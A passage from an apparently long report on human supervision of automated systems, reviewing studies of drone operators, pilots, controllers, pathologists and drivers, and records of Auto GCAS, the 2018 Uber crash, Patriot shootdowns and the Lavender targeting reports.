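In one study, 26 students taking a course on drone software watched recordings of simulated missions and described what was happening. In some recordings, a drone had misread the scene, and in one it had mistaken a ball for a person and begun to follow it. When events happened at the same time, 83% of the students could not understand or check all of them. The students only watched and made no decisions, so operators who also had to intervene would probably have found it harder. The exercise was meant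 to improve the design and had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how well the students would have coped without explanations.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang redesigned the screen so that the detailed box opened only when a drone's confidence in its decision fell below a set level. Otherwise, a coloured border around the drone's entry showed that it was acting by itself. They paired each event with the resulting action, as in "mist detected, flying lower", and made an icon blink when a drone needed manual control. They also added the camera frames on which the decision was based to the box, so that the operator could check the decision without searching for the right video.

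Unlike the vehicle charts, the camera frames let the operator check what the drone perceived as well as what it calculated from it, so an operator who sees the frame will recognise a ball. But under the confidence rule, the box opens to show the picture only when the drone is unsure whether it has found a person, which means a drone confidently following a ball shows only a coloured border. The operator can still open that drone's video, but must first suspect a mistake while supervising several other drones. Some explanations should therefore open at random, or whenever a decision would change the mission, however confident the drone is.

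## Studies with pilots, controllers, pathologists and drivers

Most people in the laboratory experiments, including the students who directed uncrewed vehicles, had only just learned their task. Airline pilots and pathologists have years of practice and may have knowledge the software lacks. They might catch wrong advice that a beginner would accept, or make better use of an explanation. Researchers have tested this mainly in simulators and on test tracks, usually with few participants because experts are hard to recruit.

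### Diverting six airliners at once

The closest professional equivalent to our drone's diversion is a NASA simulation described in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016). Twelve airline pilots, all but one with more than 10,000 flight hours, worked from the ground to find landing places for six aircraft at a time. A program, the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, recommended an airport and runway for each aircraft, and the pilots could accept it or choose another. They worked under time pressure, but the paper gives no limit in seconds.

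The pilots saw one of three versions of each recommendation. The first gave only the airport, runway, type of approach and distance. The second added the chance of landing on the first attempt, for example 55%. The third also gave the reasons for that figure, such as the weather on the way. With every version, pilots could open the weather reports and approach charts, and could ask the planner to assess other airports.

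With the plain version, pilots checked the reports or charts behind the recommendation 62–65% of the time. With either of the fuller versions, they did so only 28–44% of the time. Whether they also looked at other airports depended on the risk:

| Share of aircraft for which pilots looked at other airports | Recommendation only | With the chance of landing | With the chance and the reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
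| Low risk (80–100% chance of landing) | 74% | 38% | 37% |
| High risk (40–65% chance of landing) | 73% | 76% | 78% |

The percentage produced nearly all of the change in how often pilots checked the data or looked elsewhere. Adding the reasons made almost no difference, although average trust ratings were highest with the reasons included. The paper's abstract also lists greater agreement with the planner as an effect of transparency, but the effect was not statistically significant. Agreement was already high, at 73–95%, so it had little room to rise.

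Less checking saves time, and it did no harm in this study because, by the planner's estimates, no available runway was ever better than the recommended one. For the same reason, the study doesn't measure overreliance. But if the planner had used an outdated weather report, pilots who saw a reassuring percentage would have been less likely to open the current report.

The percentage also showed only how risky the landing was, when pilots needed to know how likely the planner was to have found the best runway. In a storm, a 55% chance may be the best available. Pilots understandably took a low figure as a reason to search, and spent time on alternatives that were all worse while other aircraft waited. A message such as "55% here, 45% at the next best runway" might have prevented some of those searches by comparing the options.

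### An assistant that answers "why"

In 2024, NASA tested a chat assistant with ten certified drone pilots. *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, describes the test, in which each pilot used four drones to map a simulated wildfire. In half of the 15-minute trials, the assistant reported the risk to the mission on a scale from 0 to 100. When the risk reached 50, it recommended a response, such as sending a drone back to base, and pilots could type "why" to get the reason. In the other trials, pilots had the same controls but had to notice problems themselves.

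Something went wrong in every trial. Either one drone's battery began to drain unusually fast, or the weather reduced visibility for all four drones.

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who acted on the battery problem | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Average time to their first action | 77.5 seconds | 43.0 seconds |
| Pilots who acted on the poor visibility | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
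| Average time to their first action | 66.8 seconds | 33.5 seconds |

The times cover only pilots who acted, and the 43-second average covers only five of the ten.

Dulchinos and colleagues report no significant difference in performance, workload, situation awareness or trust, but the number of pilots who acted suggests that the assistant had an effect. Eight pilots acted on the battery problem only when they had the assistant, and none acted only when they didn't. If the assistant made no difference, chance would produce such a one-sided result less than 1% of the time (2 × 0.5⁸ = 0.008). For visibility, the split was five to none, which chance would produce about 6% of the time. The researchers designed the study to explore measures rather than test hypotheses, and a real effect can easily fail to show up in average ratings from ten people.

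The assistant mainly raised an alarm. Without it, pilots had no risk score, alert or recommendation, so the comparison can't isolate the value of the reasons. The paper doesn't report how often pilots typed "why". Several pilots said they wanted the reasoning without having to ask for it, and one complained that the text over the risk score vanished too quickly to read.

Some pilots opened a preview of the response before carrying it out, so their time can be split into two stages. With the assistant, they opened the preview 17 to 25 seconds after the problem began and confirmed the action about 7.5 seconds later. Without it, they took 60 to 74 seconds to open the preview and another 10 to 13 to confirm. They spent most of the time noticing the problem, and the assistant shortened that stage the most. Even at the assisted speed, a supervisor with 12 seconds to cancel a landing at Site B would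 have been too late.

Half of the pilots with the assistant carried out their first response without previewing it. This did no harm, because the recommendations suited the problems, but they might have carried out a recommendation for the wrong drone just as readily. The score of ten out of ten is also weaker evidence than it seems, because ten pilots could all succeed by chance even if the true failure rate were about 26%.

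### Asking before taking over

In both NASA studies, the software made proposals and the pilots acted on them. The US Army has tested a program that can take tasks from a pilot and give them back. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, November 2025) describes an experiment with 24 Army aviators, who had flown about 2,600 hours on average. At a desktop simulator, they simultaneously watched warning lights, answered radio calls, kept a moving circle on a target and balanced fuel tanks.

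The program estimated the pilot's workload and could take over any of the four tasks, which it performed about as well as a beginner. In the voluntary version, a switch changed colour to suggest a handoff, and the pilot decided whether to make it. In the forced version, the program took over and returned tasks without the pilot's approval. In half of the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the limits at which the program would take over or return tasks.

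Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel raised workload and that voluntary handoffs helped aviators stay aware of the situation and trust the program appropriately. They recommend hiding the panel during demanding flights and asking aviators before each handoff.

The evidence for asking first is reasonable but mixed. When questioned during pauses in the simulation, the aviators scored 82–85% on what the situation meant with voluntary handoffs, compared with 57–70% with forced ones. But with voluntary handoffs they did slightly worse on questions about the immediate state of the tasks. They also spent less time looking at the fuel tanks while the program managed them. The researchers take this as a sign of trust, but the trust questionnaire showed no significant difference. Because the program scores only about 80%, looking less could equally be a sign of complacency.

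The case against the panel has a bigger problem, because the report's text and its published averages disagree. These are the averages over both kinds of handoff, with higher scores meaning better performance in every row except workload:

| | Panel hidden | Panel shown |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Efficiency at handling several tasks | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score for watching the warning lights | 65.2 | 67.5 |
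| Questions about what the situation meant | 78% | 70% |
| Questions about what would happen next | 29% | 63% |

According to the text, the panel made aviators worse at handling several tasks and at predicting events, but according to the averages they were better at both. The averages match the text only on the questions about meaning. The differences in the last four rows were statistically significant, but self-rated workload hardly changed. Either the averages or the conclusions must have the direction wrong. The report's main statistical tests can't settle which, because they show only that a group of measures differed between conditions, not whether they improved.

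Until someone resolves this, the report is a poor reason to hide a system's reasoning from pilots. Its panel also differed from most explanations because it showed pilots when the program would take over a task, but not whether the program was doing the task correctly.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Air traffic controllers often have several safe ways to keep two aircraft apart. One controller may prefer to turn the faster aircraft, while another may prefer to send the slower one behind. A controller might reject sound advice because it isn't what they would have done.

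MUFASA, a European research project, tested whether air traffic controllers respond differently to advice that matches their own solutions. In the experiment reported in *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2016), 16 controllers first solved simulated conflicts themselves. They later faced disguised versions of the same conflicts, with advice that seemed to come from a computer. Some of the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and some was a colleague's different solution. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster.

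TU Delft's *Studying factors underlying automation acceptance* reports that controllers still rejected 61 of 256 replays, or 23.8%. It suggests two possible reasons: controllers may be inconsistent over time, or they may dislike advice from any source, including a colleague. It also describes an extension of the project to test both ideas and whether explaining the advice affects acceptance. MAHALO, a later European project, studied similar questions using machine-learning software that could imitate a controller's style or propose its own best solution, with more or less explanation.

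If controllers reject a quarter of their own solutions when these are replayed to them, an explanation can't reasonably be expected to bring acceptance close to 100%. A rejection is underreliance only if the alternative is worse. That was the case in the vehicle experiments, where one plan was right and the other wrong, but a controller who rejects a replay may replace it with something equally safe. The 256 decisions also came from only 16 people, so a few stubborn or inconsistent controllers could account for many of the rejections.

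A drone company could train its software to divert drones as each supervisor would. The supervisors would probably accept more of its proposals, but the software would also copy their omissions, such as never checking for football matches.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

Pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, partly to decide whether the sample is suitable for genetic tests. Counting every cell would take too long, so they judge by eye, and their estimates vary widely. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used this routine task to study AI advice under time pressure. Their 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two trainee pathologists and one non-physician who worked with such samples. Fifteen had more than 15 years of experience.

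Each participant made estimates for 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, for the same images with an AI's estimate shown. In both rounds, half of the images had a 10-second countdown. The AI's estimates came from a working program rather than a script. They were very accurate for about half of the images and had substantial errors for the rest.

| Average error, in percentage points | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
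|---|---|---|
| Alone | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With the AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

The AI made estimates significantly more accurate overall. There was borderline evidence that the countdown increased errors when people worked alone, and no clear increase when they had the AI.

To measure reliance, Rosbach and colleagues calculated how far each person had moved towards the AI:

weight on the AI = |final − first| ÷ (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

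If a pathologist's first estimate was 20%, the AI's estimate was 40% and the pathologist's final answer was 30%, the weight would be 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase. In this example, the final answer would rise from 29.6% to 30.8%, which few pathologists would notice.

Some of the rise may not be reliance, because the formula counts any change in a pathologist's estimate, even one away from the AI's. A pathologist who moved from 20% to 10% when the AI's estimate was 40% would get a weight of 0.25. People in a hurry probably give less consistent estimates, which alone could raise the average. The pattern was similar in a second analysis, which accounts for direction. The AI's influence rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while that of the pathologist's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A group that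 repeated the task without the AI would have shown how much estimates change anyway.

The earlier studies of time pressure that Rosbach and colleagues cite disagree about its effect on reliance, as the laboratory experiments did.

One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the pathologist changed their estimate from one side of this threshold to the other to agree with the AI. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38, even though the AI reduced the average error of the estimates. Both can happen because a move from 60% to 50% can improve an estimate without affecting whether the sample is judged suitable for the test, while a smaller move from 27% to 23% reverses that decision.

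Those 38 cases are about 7% of the 560 estimates, and the rate was the same with and without the countdown. It is not directly comparable with the overreliance rates in earlier experiments, which count only cases where the advice was wrong. The 560 estimates include many where the AI was right or the pathologist had already been wrong, so the share of wrong advice that pathologists accepted must have been higher than 7%.

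The researchers also suggest that time pressure made these errors worse. The average error was 27.8 points in the 19 cases with the countdown and 19.4 points in the 19 cases without it. With so few cases and such widely scattered errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The screen showed how the AI had reached its estimate by marking the cells it had detected and displaying typical examples. Experts still followed some wrong advice with this evidence in front of them. Because the explanation was always shown, the experiment can't establish whether it helped.

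Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what a person already believes, in what appears to be the same experiment. When the AI's estimate was close to a pathologist's own mistaken one, the pathologist was more likely to give a final estimate near the AI's, and felt more confident. The countdown increased reliance on the AI in general but, contrary to the researchers' expectations, weakened this link. Hurried pathologists seem to have followed the AI more whether or not it agreed with them.

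Part of the link is unavoidable, because a pathologist who ignored the AI and repeated an earlier estimate would also finish close to an AI that agreed with that estimate. But it is still dangerous when the person and the AI make the same mistake, as in the face-matching experiments. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of doctors who judged the risk of repeated ear infections with an AI's help. Almost none of them revised a wrong diagnosis after the AI had confirmed it, and such cases made up two-thirds of all errors.

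### Drivers and takeover requests

Drivers are usually experienced at driving but not at supervising a car that drives itself. When the car reaches the limit of what it can handle, it may issue a takeover request, telling the driver to resume control. The driver then has to look up, understand the traffic, and steer or brake. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, found that 26 drivers in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. At 30 metres per second, a car travels 57 metres in 1.9 seconds and 771 metres in 25.7. An explanation on the dashboard would compete with the road for the driver's attention during that time.

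Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015), in *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, had 64 people drive a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself and gave a spoken warning beforehand. People drove poorly when told only what the car was doing, such as "The car is braking". They drove better when told why, such as "Obstacle ahead", and preferred those messages. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings.

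This seems to contradict the suggestion by Chen and colleagues that hurried operators can do without reasons. But "Obstacle ahead" may have helped because it directed drivers' eyes to the road, rather than because it explained the car's decision. Drivers can feel a car brake, so they learn little from an announcement that it is braking. The drone supervisor can't feel the drone turn, so an announcement of the turn would provide new information.

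A car can also explain a takeover request after the driver has taken over, so the explanation takes no time from the takeover itself. Körber, Prasch and Bengler (2018), in *Why Do I Have to Drive Now?*, tested this with 40 people in a simulator, some of whom received an explanation after each takeover request. Those who did felt they understood the system and the requests better, but they did not trust or accept the system more. The practical value of such explanations depends on whether they help drivers respond to the next request, which a feeling of understanding doesn't establish.

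Sometimes the car issues no takeover request because it hasn't detected the danger. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes test-track experiments, involving Volvo, that created this situation. Drivers supervised a car that steered and braked reliably for about 30 minutes. Then the vehicle ahead changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag in the road, and the automated car did nothing to avoid it.

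Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed even though they were looking at the object. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and that they had to supervise it, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The drivers who crashed had enough information to see the danger but apparently expected the car to deal with it. Because the sample was small, the true crash rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%. The rate might be lower on a public road, because drivers on a test track may assume that the organisers will keep them safe.

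The result also shows the limits of instructions given in advance. Drivers knew that the car could fail, but they had just watched it succeed for half an hour. A display reading "No obstacle detected" while a car stood in the lane would have shown them that it was failing now. The display would have to show what the car had detected, as the camera frames in DroneResponse did, and drivers would need to notice it in the few seconds before the crash.

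More recent driving research has concentrated on passengers' reactions. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) gave 39 people in an immersive simulator either specific or vague explanations of a self-driving car's actions. Specific explanations made people feel safer when the car perceived the road accurately, but more anxious when the explanations revealed its mistakes. That anxiety is unpleasant for a passenger who can't intervene, but it could be the right response for a supervisor who can brake.

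Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people simulated drives in which some explanations were wrong. People rated the car's driving ability lower when its explanations contained errors, even though the driving was identical. That judgement makes sense if the explanation reflects what guided the car, but in the driving models that Manalu and colleagues tested, the written reasons often had little connection with the planned path. People who judge such a car by its explanations could therefore trust its driving too little or too much. Neither study establishes whether an explanation helps a driver take over in time.

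### What expertise changes

Experienced people seem to rely less on advice. In the pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues divided experience into four bands, from under 5 years to over 15. The weight pathologists gave the AI's advice fell by about 0.06 with each band, or 0.18 from the bottom band to the top. If the AI and the pathologist disagreed by 20 points, the most experienced would move about 3.6 points less toward the AI's answer than the least experienced. Only two participants were in the bottom band, so the estimate depends mostly on differences among people with at least five years of practice.

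The veterans relied less on the advice, but they may not have judged it better. The analysis doesn't separate right advice from wrong, so they may have rejected more of both. Since the AI reduced the average error, some of them may have done better by following it more.

Confidence is no better as a guide, so a company couldn't safely let supervisors skip a check whenever they felt certain. Pathologists who were surer of their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, while those who felt surer once they had its help relied on it more. The AI's help also raised average confidence from 3.3 to 3.6 on a five-point scale.

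Expertise also affects how people use explanations. Beginners may accept an explanation because they can't judge it, while experts may know enough to argue with any explanation they dislike. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study in which participants decided whether to admit or discharge cancer patients with COVID-19. The participants used the AI's explanations to justify decisions they had already made, and kept to those decisions when the explanations contradicted them.

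Experts who disagree with the software are sometimes right. In interviews after the NASA diversion study, pilots said that two of the most important factors in an emergency were the distance to the airport and whether it had services and facilities for their airline. The planner considered distance, but airline facilities were not among its main factors. A pilot who rejected its best runway for an airport with the airline's own mechanics would have counted as disagreeing with the planner, though the decision may have been sound. The drone supervisor who knows about the football match is in the same position. An explanation that lists the factors the software considered lets these operators see which ones it left out.

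However, experts don't always recognise good reasoning when they see it. After working through two scenarios with the reasons on the screen, one of the NASA pilots suggested what they thought was a better way for the planner to make decisions, but it was effectively the method the planner already used. Either the pilot had been too busy to read the reasons, or they couldn't work out the method from a list of reasons for each runway.

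None of these studies shows how experts behave after months with the same system. The NASA drone pilots had about an hour of training before their first trials and met a problem every 15 minutes. They knew researchers were watching and had good reason to expect problems. A professional supervisor might go weeks without seeing a bad diversion. Some of Volvo's drivers stopped expecting trouble after half an hour of reliable driving.

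Companies could study this without waiting for accidents. Airport security services insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and record whether screeners notice them. A drone company could similarly run the simulator test suggested earlier during a supervisor's normal shift, with simulated faulty diversions at unpredictable times. It would have to keep these cases rare, because supervisors who saw one every few minutes would come to expect them, as they would in a rehearsed experiment.

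## What records of deployed systems show

Accident investigations, flight records and software logs describe operators at work, with real deadlines and consequences. The most precise ones time events to a fraction of a second, so we can compare the time operators needed with the time the system left them.

These records have no comparison group, because nobody can rerun a crash with a different warning on the screen. They also over-represent failures. Suppose the drone company's supervisors stop 95 of every 100 wrong diversions. Those 95 flights end normally and leave at most a line in a log, while investigators may spend months on each of the other five. Anyone who read only those five investigations would conclude that supervisors never catch an error. Investigators also know which second mattered, but the operator had no reason to expect that second to differ from the one before.

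The table lists five records that together cover all three modes of supervision. Some of the labels are approximate, for reasons given below.

| System | Mode | What it predicted | What the operator saw or heard | Time to respond | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 ground-collision avoidance | Out of the loop for an unconscious pilot | The aircraft would hit the ground | Two converging arrowheads | Almost none | The aircraft pulled up |
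| Uber test car, 2018 | On the loop | Until the last 1.5 seconds, that a pedestrian was not in the car's path | An alarm | 0.2 seconds | The pedestrian died |
| Patriot missile batteries, 2003 | On the loop, by the maker's description | Allied aircraft were enemy missiles | A missile track on a screen | About a minute in one case | Three airmen died |
| Lavender, reported in 2024 | In the loop | A person probably belonged to a militant group | A name marked as a target | About 20 seconds, by one account | Air strikes |
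| Claude Code, 2026 | In the loop, unless the user changes the setting | A command would serve the user's task | The command and a request for approval | No limit | Users approved 97% of requests |

### An aircraft that pulls itself up

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may have passed out in a hard turn, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated too long on a target. A US Air Force tester quoted by DefenceTalk counted 34 such accidents in the service's F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

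The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain. According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tested it, the autopilot takes over at the instant the predicted path meets the terrain. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g, five times normal gravity, until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Because the rule is so simple, "your path meets the ground" explains it completely and faithfully.

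The pilot can cancel the manoeuvre at any time, so a conscious pilot is technically on the loop. But the system acts so late that the pilot hardly has time to consider cancelling. Its first save came during a steep strafing attack, when it pulled the aircraft up "at the very last possible second", as a programme manager told Air Force Magazine. An unconscious pilot is out of the loop. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit describes a trainee from an allied country who blacked out under high g-forces, when no warning could have helped him, and survived because the system recovered the aircraft.

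The system intervenes late by design, because acting two seconds earlier would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose, and they might switch it off. Test pilots' trust in the system depended partly on how rarely it intervened unnecessarily and partly on whether its recovery resembled the one they would have flown. The air traffic controllers similarly preferred advice that matched their own solutions.

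The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from F-16 maker Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page is dated, so the totals may come from different years.

We can check the reported saves against the earlier accident rate of about 2.6 a year. The laboratory's page mentions an event in 2019, so its count covers at least four years and averages no more than about 2.5 saves a year. The two rates are close, as we would expect if most saves were real and the system now prevented most accidents of this kind. The comparison is rough because the size of the fleet and the kind of flying changed, and not every F-16 had the system.

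Counting an event as a save also requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. That judgement is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a dive, but a pilot in a strafing run might have pulled up half a second later without help. Save counts also leave out unneeded activations and crashes the system failed to prevent. They have the opposite bias to accident reports because the people who built the system count the saves.

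Pilots get one piece of advance information, from two arrowheads on the head-up display, a transparent screen in their line of sight. The arrowheads move towards each other as the system comes closer to acting, and meet when it takes over. This is level 3 information in SAT terms, and pilots can take it in without reading any text.

*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with US Air Force F-16 pilots about the system, including how well they understood it and what they thought of its display. The pilots generally trusted it, partly because they knew it had saved lives. But the cue that showed how close it was to acting could change how they flew. A pilot who can see the remaining margin might break off an attack sooner, or press on because the arrowheads are still apart. A pilot who presses on for that reason is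 using an emergency system to judge how low it is safe to go, which its designers didn't intend. Only flight data, not interviews, could show how often this happens.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

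| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What it predicted or did | The operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path | Looking down since about 6 seconds before impact |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | Looking down |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or moving along the next lane | Looking down |
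| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Looking down |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's lane; too late to steer around; braking suppressed for 1 second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; gradual slowing planned | Looking at the road |
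| 0.02 | – | – | Takes the steering wheel |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the software could not predict where she was going. It did not allow for pedestrians crossing the road outside a marked crossing. Whenever it reclassified her, as a "vehicle" or a "bicycle", it also discarded her earlier positions, so it treated her as a new object with no history of moving towards the car's lane.

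Uber's software suppressed braking as a precaution against false alarms. When a situation called for very hard braking, the software waited a second to check that the danger was real, and Uber relied on the operator to act in the meantime. The car gave no alert when that second began. Once it ended, the car would apply the maximum permitted braking if that could still prevent the crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

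The NTSB calculated from its braking tests that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond. To stop before hitting her, the driver would have had to brake fully no later than about 2 seconds before impact. The software detected the emergency 0.8 seconds later. Even an immediate alarm would have come too late for a person to stop the car, though braking or swerving might still have helped.

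The operator had responded to a proper warning earlier in the same trip. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system announced that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. In the crash she had 0.2 seconds. Apart from such alerts, the tablet beside her showed only the route and the car's movement, not what the car had detected or how uncertain those detections were.

The repeated changes of classification were a sign that something was wrong. A tone at 5.2 seconds, when the software first registered an unknown object, would have left about 3 seconds before the last chance to stop, only as long as she took to respond earlier. But the car must have encountered many objects it couldn't identify, and operators would soon have ignored a tone that sounded for all of them. A better trigger might have been an object near the car's lane whose classification kept changing. An engineer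 could test this rule on old recordings by counting how often the tone would have sounded on uneventful trips.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. She was streaming a television programme on her phone, looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and once kept her eyes off the road for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor assessment of risk, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had put two people in each test car until the previous autumn, when it gave both jobs to one person. This operator had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had good reason to expect another uneventful trip. In Volvo's test-track study, more than a quarter of the drivers crashed even though they had their eyes on the road.

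Uber had also turned off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, because its radar could interfere with Uber's and the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. In the simulations, its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked by itself at 1.4 seconds, avoiding the pedestrian in 17 cases and slowing to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a separate track test with a dummy also showed the car stopping in time or slowing greatly. The operator's 3-second response would have been too slow to stop the car after the warning, but the automatic braking didn't depend on her response.

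After the crash, Uber removed the 1-second suppression, kept the Volvo system on, and changed its software to store where an object had been. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have begun braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate, made when it already knew the details of the crash.

We can't infer from one death how often operators failed. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing the road outside crosswalks. Most of those encounters must have ended without harm, either because the car responded adequately or because the operator took over. But the crash shows how a supervisor with full power to intervene can receive a warning too late to use it.

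### Patriot crews and friendly aircraft

The US Army's Patriot system detects aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at them. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) explains that the system had mistaken both jets for enemy missiles. In a third incident, a US jet fired on a Patriot radar.

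According to Brookings, Raytheon, which makes the Patriot, has described it as having automated operations with "man-in-the-loop (human) override". The label is misleading, because an operator with an override is on the loop. In the Tornado case, however, the crew fired after the computer classified the aircraft as a missile, which is closer to in-the-loop supervision.

The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry (2004) found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. The Tornado was returning to base, but on their screen it looked like an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, descending towards them. It did not answer the electronic signal that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer, probably because its equipment had lost power. The battery also lacked full communications, which limited its ability to check with anyone else.

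A minute wasn't enough, though it is five times the window in the drone example. The board concluded that training had taught crews to react quickly and trust the system. It also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting would have been fatal if the missile had been real, so the crew could not have known that delay was safer.

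A reason for the classification might have helped the crew more than a label. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq was thought to have. A message such as "classified from speed and descent; no reply to identification signal" would have shown the crew that the evidence was indirect. It might also have prompted them to ask whether a friendly aircraft was due, but they would have needed time and a working link to someone who knew.

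The Navy jet was shot down ten days later. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) how a commander told a battery to bring its launchers to "ready" after its screens showed an apparent missile. The commander meant the order as preparation, but the battery was in automatic mode and fired by itself once the launchers were ready. If this account is right, people who expected to decide whether to fire had unknowingly handed that decision to the system.

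The US Army Research Laboratory began reviewing the shootdowns in early 2004. Armed Forces Journal reports that the general who had asked for the review was worried about crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the laboratory with long experience of the Patriot, later wrote a paper about the lessons for CNAS, a think tank in Washington. In its introduction to the paper, CNAS attributes the shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures. That seems fairer than blaming the crews' attention, since they were watching their screens and the screens showed a missile.

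The Patriot's error rate depends heavily on the denominator. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, all or nearly all successfully. Adding the two allied jets gives 11 engagements, 18% of them against friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the Board estimated that Patriots had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, which makes the error rate a few in a million. That rate is useful to a pilot judging whether it is safe to fly past a Patriot. A crew member deciding whether to believe the system when it classifies a target as a missile needs the 18% figure, which a long run of quiet shifts does not reveal.

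### Twenty seconds for a target

In April 2024, the online magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers then authorised the strikes, so humans were in the loop. The magazine's later article *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* stresses that these were not fully autonomous weapons.

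According to the original report, quoted in Longreads (2024), the army did not require officers to check why Lavender had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. One source said people often acted as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was a man. Common Dreams reported that a source identified as B., possibly the same person, spoke of "just a few seconds".

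In the accounts, officers had twenty seconds, enough to read about 80 words, but the system gave them little beyond its verdict. They checked whether the target was a man, which could catch only one kind of mistake. An opinion piece in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) repeats the report's figure of a 10% error rate and gives two examples: someone with the same name as a Hamas member, and someone who had inherited a phone number. The check would have missed either mistake if the person was a man.

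The time pressure came from the number of names and the demand for strikes; nothing in the task itself required a 20-second limit. The Patriot crew, by contrast, believed a missile was descending on them, and the Uber car was covering 20 metres a second. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each name could get through 180 an hour, and at the reported error rate 18 of them would be wrong. A better explanation doesn't help if the procedure gives nobody time or reason to read it.

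The Israeli military rejects this account. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the military says the computer's output is only advisory and people make the key decisions. In a statement to the Guardian, it denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and described its systems as tools that help analysts.

The disagreement is partly about words, since "humans decide" and "rubber stamp" could both describe an officer who makes the final decision in 20 seconds. The factual dispute is whether officers examined independent evidence before each strike.

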